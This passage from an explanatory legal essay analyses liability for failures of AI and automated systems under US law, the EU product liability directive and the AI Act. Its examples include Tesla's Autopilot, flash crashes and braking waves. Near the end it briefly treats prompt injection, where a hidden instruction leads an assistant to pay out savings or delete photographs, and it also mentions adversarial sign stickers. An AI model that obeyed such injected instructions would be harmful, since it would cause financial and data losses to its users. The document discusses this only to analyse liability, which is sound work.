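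Faults that a model learns in training are harder to classify, but they are probably design defects. If a model learned exactly what its training objective rewarded, it is difficult to say that it departed from its design. Describing the intended design more broadly, as "a car that brakes only when it should", would make every failure a manufacturing defect, and courts would never need the rule on design. To prove a design defect, the claimant has to show that a different objective or different data would have prevented the accident, and usually only the developer can retrain the model to find out. The claimant can more easily criticise the ordinary code around the model, for example by pointing to a missing limit.

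After the Tempe crash, a claimant could have argued that Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was a reasonable alternative design, because it existed before the crash and avoided the collision in most of Volvo's simulations. Uber's later repairs would have been less useful as evidence, because US federal courts generally do not accept a repair after an accident as proof of a defect. Uber settled with members of the victim's family, so no court ruled on the design.

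A jury did consider a similar design in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019 a Tesla using its Autopilot driver-assistance system ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, at about 60 mph and hit a parked car. The crash killed a 22-year-old woman and seriously injured her boyfriend. The driver had his foot on the accelerator and was reaching for a phone he had dropped. The claimants argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not meant for and did too little to keep them paying attention, while Tesla blamed the driver.

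In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found both a defective design and a failure to warn. It assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla, so Tesla owed about $43 million of the $129 million in compensation. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, and the trial judge later upheld the verdict. A driver's inattention therefore does not necessarily relieve the manufacturer of liability. But juries don't give detailed reasons, so other courts can't tell exactly which feature made the car defective.

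California's AB 316, a law in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that somebody else was partly at fault. A developer can still argue, for example, that no careful developer would have foreseen what the model did. That is close to Matthias's argument about machines that learn, so AB 316 rules out only the simplest version of his argument.

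### The European directive on defective products

Developers will find that argument harder to use in the European Union. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces product liability rules from 1985, makes manufacturers strictly liable for a product that lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Article 4 defines software as a product, whether it runs in a car or in the cloud. In the United States, it is still an open question whether software sold on its own is a product. The directive doesn't cover bare source code or the content of files such as e-books, and it exempts free open-source software that isn't supplied commercially.

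Under Article 7, a court assessing a product's safety must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after the sale. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The maker of Matthias's lift could not escape liability just by proving that nobody could predict its choices. (The executive would still have no claim, because missing a meeting is not an injury.)

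Manufacturers normally have a defence if the defect probably arose after they sold the product. Article 11 withdraws this defence when the defect comes from software under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. For example, Tesla's October 2021 update caused false braking in cars that customers already owned. Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, so a company can't rely on its own ignorance.

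Articles 9 and 10 make it easier to prove a claim. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose what it knows. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage, or that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.

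Article 10 contains another presumption for complex technology. If a claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its link to the damage, even after disclosure, they need to show only that the defect or link is likely. They do not have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. This could change the result in countries whose courts normally require a high degree of probability. The manufacturer can still try to rebut each presumption.

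### Application date and national laws

The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which the European Union corrected in May 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules, so a crash in 2030 could fall under either set, depending on when the car went on sale. A major software change might bring an older car under the new rules, because under the preamble a substantially modified product counts as newly supplied.

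All 27 member states must put the directive into national law by the same date. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps and five had shown no public progress. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that Germany published its law on 27 October. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) lists only Hungary and Croatia as finished about two months before the deadline, but Reed Smith gives the date and number of the Lithuanian act.

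A victim in a country that misses the deadline normally can't sue a manufacturer under the directive itself, because directives bind governments, not private companies. National laws will also differ slightly. Finland will continue to deny manufacturers the defence for undiscoverable defects, as the directive allows. Finland and Sweden also plan a lower threshold than "excessive" difficulty of proof for presuming a defect, though Reed Smith doubts that the directive permits this.

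Great Britain keeps its older rules for now. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform in England and Wales, proposed treating software and AI systems as products. The Commission's final report is expected in late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), and the government would then decide whether to legislate.

### Losses outside the directive

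Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage. Article 6 covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It excludes data used for professional purposes and property that the owner uses only for work. The preamble also excludes pure economic loss, meaning a loss of money that doesn't result from an injury or from damage to something the claimant owns.

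This leaves out most of the losses in a flash crash. Suppose an investor owned shares worth $40 each and a market order sold them for $18 on 6 May 2010. The exchanges cancelled trades only if the price had moved by at least 60%, and this price was 55% below the earlier one, so the sale stood and the investor lost $22 a share. Even if this happened under the new rules and the investor could prove that one firm's trading program was defective, the directive would give them no compensation, because nobody was hurt and no property was damaged.

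The directive would not have covered Knight's trading losses either, or the business that companies lost during the AWS outage. US courts also usually refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses, partly because one mistake can affect an unlimited number of people. Authorities can still punish misconduct, as with Knight's penalty and Sarao's conviction, but this does not necessarily compensate investors.

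Contracts may not help customers either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan, the US bank, leaves clients to bear the losses of its AI agent. Under the directive, a company that sells an agent under its own brand counts as a manufacturer and cannot use a contract to exclude its liability for the damage the directive covers. That damage does not include purely financial losses, so a bank's terms can still leave clients to bear them, as far as national law allows.

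The European Commission had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help victims prove fault in ordinary negligence claims. It could have helped victims recover financial losses in countries that compensate them. The Commission withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, according to Ganado Advocates' *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026). The withdrawal leaves such claims mainly to national law.

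In October 2026, members of the European Parliament were divided over whether to revive the idea. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Green member: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." Her comparison is a fair reply to anyone who treats innovation as an excuse, but product liability already covers exploding chargers. The case for a new law is stronger for failures that injure nobody and damage no private property.

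Accidents during testing are another gap. Jahangir (2026) discusses them with the Italian MEP Brando Benifei in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, as part of the renewed debate on liability. If a company tests a model only internally and outside Europe, it has neither placed the model on the EU market nor put it into service there. In any case, Hugging Face is a company, so it could not have used the directive against OpenAI and would have to rely on negligence or on laws against computer intrusion.

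### Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates systems before they cause harm. Article 15 covers all three kinds of failure by requiring "high-risk" AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Developers must make these systems as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. If a system keeps learning after release, they must reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs return as inputs. They must also take suitable measures against attacks, including poisoned training data and adversarial examples.

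The Act's provision on feedback loops mainly concerns systems that learn from their own biased results, rather than trading programs that react to each other. For example, police may patrol an area because a program predicted crime there, record more offences as a result and feed those records back into the program. The booksellers' programs didn't learn, and neither pricing books nor trading shares is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, although assessing a person's creditworthiness is. Article 15 also largely doesn't apply to cars, because the EU regulates them through separate vehicle-safety laws. The Commission has to incorporate the Act's requirements into those laws.

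Amendments in force since 27 July 2026 have also postponed these duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit decisions, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

Article 15 of the AI Act gives victims no right to compensation, but it could help them claim it under the product liability directive. If Article 15 counts as a mandatory safety requirement under that directive, a court would presume that a medical AI system was defective once an injured patient proved that the developer had ignored adversarial examples. The presumption applies only if the requirement was meant to prevent the kind of damage the patient suffered. No court has yet decided how the two laws interact.

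### When every company followed the rules

The victim of an emergent failure may be unable to identify a defective product. Under Article 7 of the directive, a court must consider the reasonably foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use together with the product. This plainly covers a smart lock and the alarm system connected to it, but it is less clear whether two makes of car are "used together" because they share a lane.

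Whether a harm was foreseeable depends heavily on how one describes it. The owner of profnath's pricing program could not have foreseen its rival's exact multiplier, but could have foreseen that automatic prices might sometimes become absurd. Courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not its details. But if they describe the kind too broadly, almost every failure becomes foreseeable.

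Following the rules is some evidence of care, but in US law it is seldom a complete defence. The directive's defence is narrower and applies only if complying with legal requirements caused the defect. If an international standard allows a short following distance but does not require it, a carmaker that chose that distance could not rely on the standard for this defence.

Causation creates a different problem when several cars contribute to a crash but correcting any one of them would not have prevented it. In road tests by Gunter and colleagues, a 6 mph slowdown grew to 25 mph along a line of seven cars. If each car amplified it by the same factor, that factor was about 1.23. Suppose a crash happens whenever the last car has to slow by more than 15 mph. Correcting one car so that it no longer amplified the slowdown would reduce the final drop to about 20 mph, and correcting two would reduce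 it to about 17 mph, so preventing the crash would require correcting at least three. A court that asked whether the crash would have happened without each individual car's fault would therefore find that none of them caused it.

US courts sometimes avoid this result by asking whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), the California Supreme Court also helped a man who could not prove which of two hunters had shot him, by requiring each hunter to prove that he was not the one. But both hunters had fired carelessly in the man's direction, so the ruling is much less useful against two carmakers if neither was careless and neither car was defective.

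Victims also have trouble gathering evidence spread across several companies. Germany's new law may make this easier because, according to A&O Shearman, courts will be able to order disclosure from suppliers, software providers and other third parties as well as the defendant. A claimant who sues one carmaker might then obtain data from the maker of the car ahead. But a third party can refuse to reveal its trade secrets, and its refusal does not create a presumption that the defendant's product was defective.

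### Who could pay for an emergent failure

The legal scholar Anat Lior proposed strict liability for AI accidents in *The AI Accident Network* (2021), so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. She treats the people and organisations involved as points in a network, and uses their connections to identify who had enough influence over the risk to be held liable. In the braking wave, this might be the company whose cruise control is in most of the cars. Liability would give that company a reason to study how its cars behave in traffic.

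The weakness of this approach is that the most influential company may not be the one that caused the most harm. A company might supply most of the cruise controls in a lane while the few cars from another maker cause most of the amplification. The largest company could try to recover part of the cost from the other, but the court would then still have to determine how much each contributed to the harm. Liability based on connections might also penalise a company for being popular rather than for making an unsafe product.

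A compensation fund like the one Erdélyi and Erdélyi suggest would pay victims without anyone having to prove who caused the accident. Suppose two million cars with automated cruise control are on the road, and braking waves cause 80 uncompensated injuries a year at an average of €50,000 each. The fund would need €4 million a year, or €2 per car. It would pay victims quickly, but a maker of safer cars would pay the same €2 per car as everyone else and have no financial reason to improve its cars. The fund could charge more for cars that amplify slowdowns in road tests, if regulators could agree on a test.

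The directive lets member states use compensation schemes for people who cannot obtain payment because nobody is liable or the liable company has no money. Article 8 describes these schemes as compensating damage from defective products, so a braking wave in which no car was defective would not qualify. Countries can still set up other schemes outside the directive. In a non-binding resolution, the German parliament asked the government to examine whether product liability claims need further protection, such as a privately financed fund. Such protection would mainly help people who have a valid claim but can't collect the money.

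Another option is to put duties on whoever runs the market where the programs interact. EU law already requires exchanges to be able to halt or restrict trading when prices move sharply, and to make member firms test their algorithms. Similarly, an online marketplace could reject a price of $23 million for a book. Because the operator can see orders from every firm, it may be able to stop a failure that no single firm could recognise.

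These duties are mainly preventive, and breaking one doesn't automatically entitle an investor to compensation. US courts generally protect exchanges from investors' claims when the exchanges are acting as regulators. A motorway has no operator that can change how the cars respond to one another, so this approach would put the duty on vehicle regulators. For financial markets, duties on the exchange seem the most practical of the three proposals, while a fund would do more for people injured on the road.

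### When an attacker causes the damage

An attacker who deliberately causes harm is liable for it, but victims often can't find the attacker or collect any money. They may therefore sue the company whose system failed. The company can argue that the attack was a superseding cause, meaning a later event that relieves it of liability for its own earlier mistake.

A crime by a third party does not always relieve a negligent company of liability for the resulting harm. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue Apartment Corp.* (1970), a US appeals court held a landlord liable after an intruder attacked a tenant in a shared hallway. The landlord knew about earlier crimes in the building but had let its security decline. If a company should take a precaution because of the risk of an attack, it can't use the attack to excuse its failure to take that precaution.

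The court reached the opposite result in *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988). A woman had died after taking Tylenol capsules laced with cyanide. The manufacturer had sealed the packaging in several ways, and the court found that it did not have to make tampering impossible. A manufacturer can thus avoid liability for a foreseeable attack if it took reasonable precautions against it.

The same reasoning could apply to prompt injection. A claimant is unlikely to succeed by arguing that the developer should have made its model immune. The claimant has a better chance if an e-mail assistant could make payments without approval, because limiting its powers was a reasonable alternative design. Published warnings, such as the National Cyber Security Centre's advice to assume that some attacks will succeed, would help show that the danger was foreseeable.

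Under Article 13 of the directive, a third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if the victim establishes that a defect also contributed to the damage. The preamble gives the example of somebody exploiting a security vulnerability. But a court may reduce compensation if the victim was at fault, for instance by negligently failing to install a security update.

*Benavides* shows how much this rule could matter, although the third party in that case was a careless driver, not an attacker. Tesla had to pay 33% of the compensation. If the directive had applied and a court had found the car defective, Tesla would have owed the victims the full amount and could then have tried to recover some of it from the driver. Tesla would not necessarily have paid more in total, because European courts usually award smaller sums.

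Article 13 does not settle whether a vulnerable product is defective. Failing to meet a mandatory cybersecurity requirement would be strong evidence of a defect, but for a new attack the court has to decide how much resistance the public is entitled to expect. A defendant would find it difficult to use the defence for undiscoverable defects if the product was vulnerable to a familiar kind of adversarial example.

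Whether the directive covers a loss also depends on the kind of damage. If a hidden instruction makes an assistant delete someone's family photographs, the directive covers the loss unless the owner can restore them from a backup at no cost. If the instruction makes the assistant send the owner's savings to a criminal, that is probably a pure economic loss, which the directive does not cover.

### The braking car in court

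Suppose the braking car went on sale in the EU after the new rules took effect, and its passenger was injured when the car behind hit it. The table compares the passenger's likely claims against the manufacturer in Europe and in the United States, where the details vary by state.

| Version | Under the EU directive | Under US product liability law | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing bug | Strong claim. Braking for nothing may count as an obvious malfunction, so the court would presume a defect | Strong claim. The corrected code is an alternative design | Whether US courts would call the bug a manufacturing or a design defect |
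| Braking wave | Uncertain claim. The passenger has to show that the car was unsafe in foreseeable traffic | Uncertain claim. A longer following gap could be the alternative design | Whether cars in one lane are "used together", and how to prove causation when several cars amplified the slowdown |
| Altered sign | Good claim if the software was less resistant to attack than the public may expect. The attacker's act does not reduce it | Good claim if the attack was foreseeable and a reasonable defence existed | How much resistance to attack the law requires |

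The driver behind may also have been following too closely. In the EU, that would not reduce what the manufacturer owes the passenger for a defective car. In many US states, the jury would divide the responsibility, and the manufacturer might pay only its share. If the driver behind was also injured and sued the manufacturer, their carelessness could reduce their compensation in either the EU or the US.

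In the braking wave case, the passenger's best evidence would be the published road tests. The manufacturer could reply that a longer gap encourages other drivers to cut in, which creates a different risk. The court would then have to compare how the two designs perform in real traffic, and the answer might depend on how many other cars were using the same cruise control.

Courts could reach different verdicts about the altered sign at different times. The low success rate that Wang and colleagues found for published stickers would help a manufacturer argue that its defences were reasonable. Its case would be weaker if it had known that its own model was one of the few that the stickers fooled every time and had left the software unchanged.
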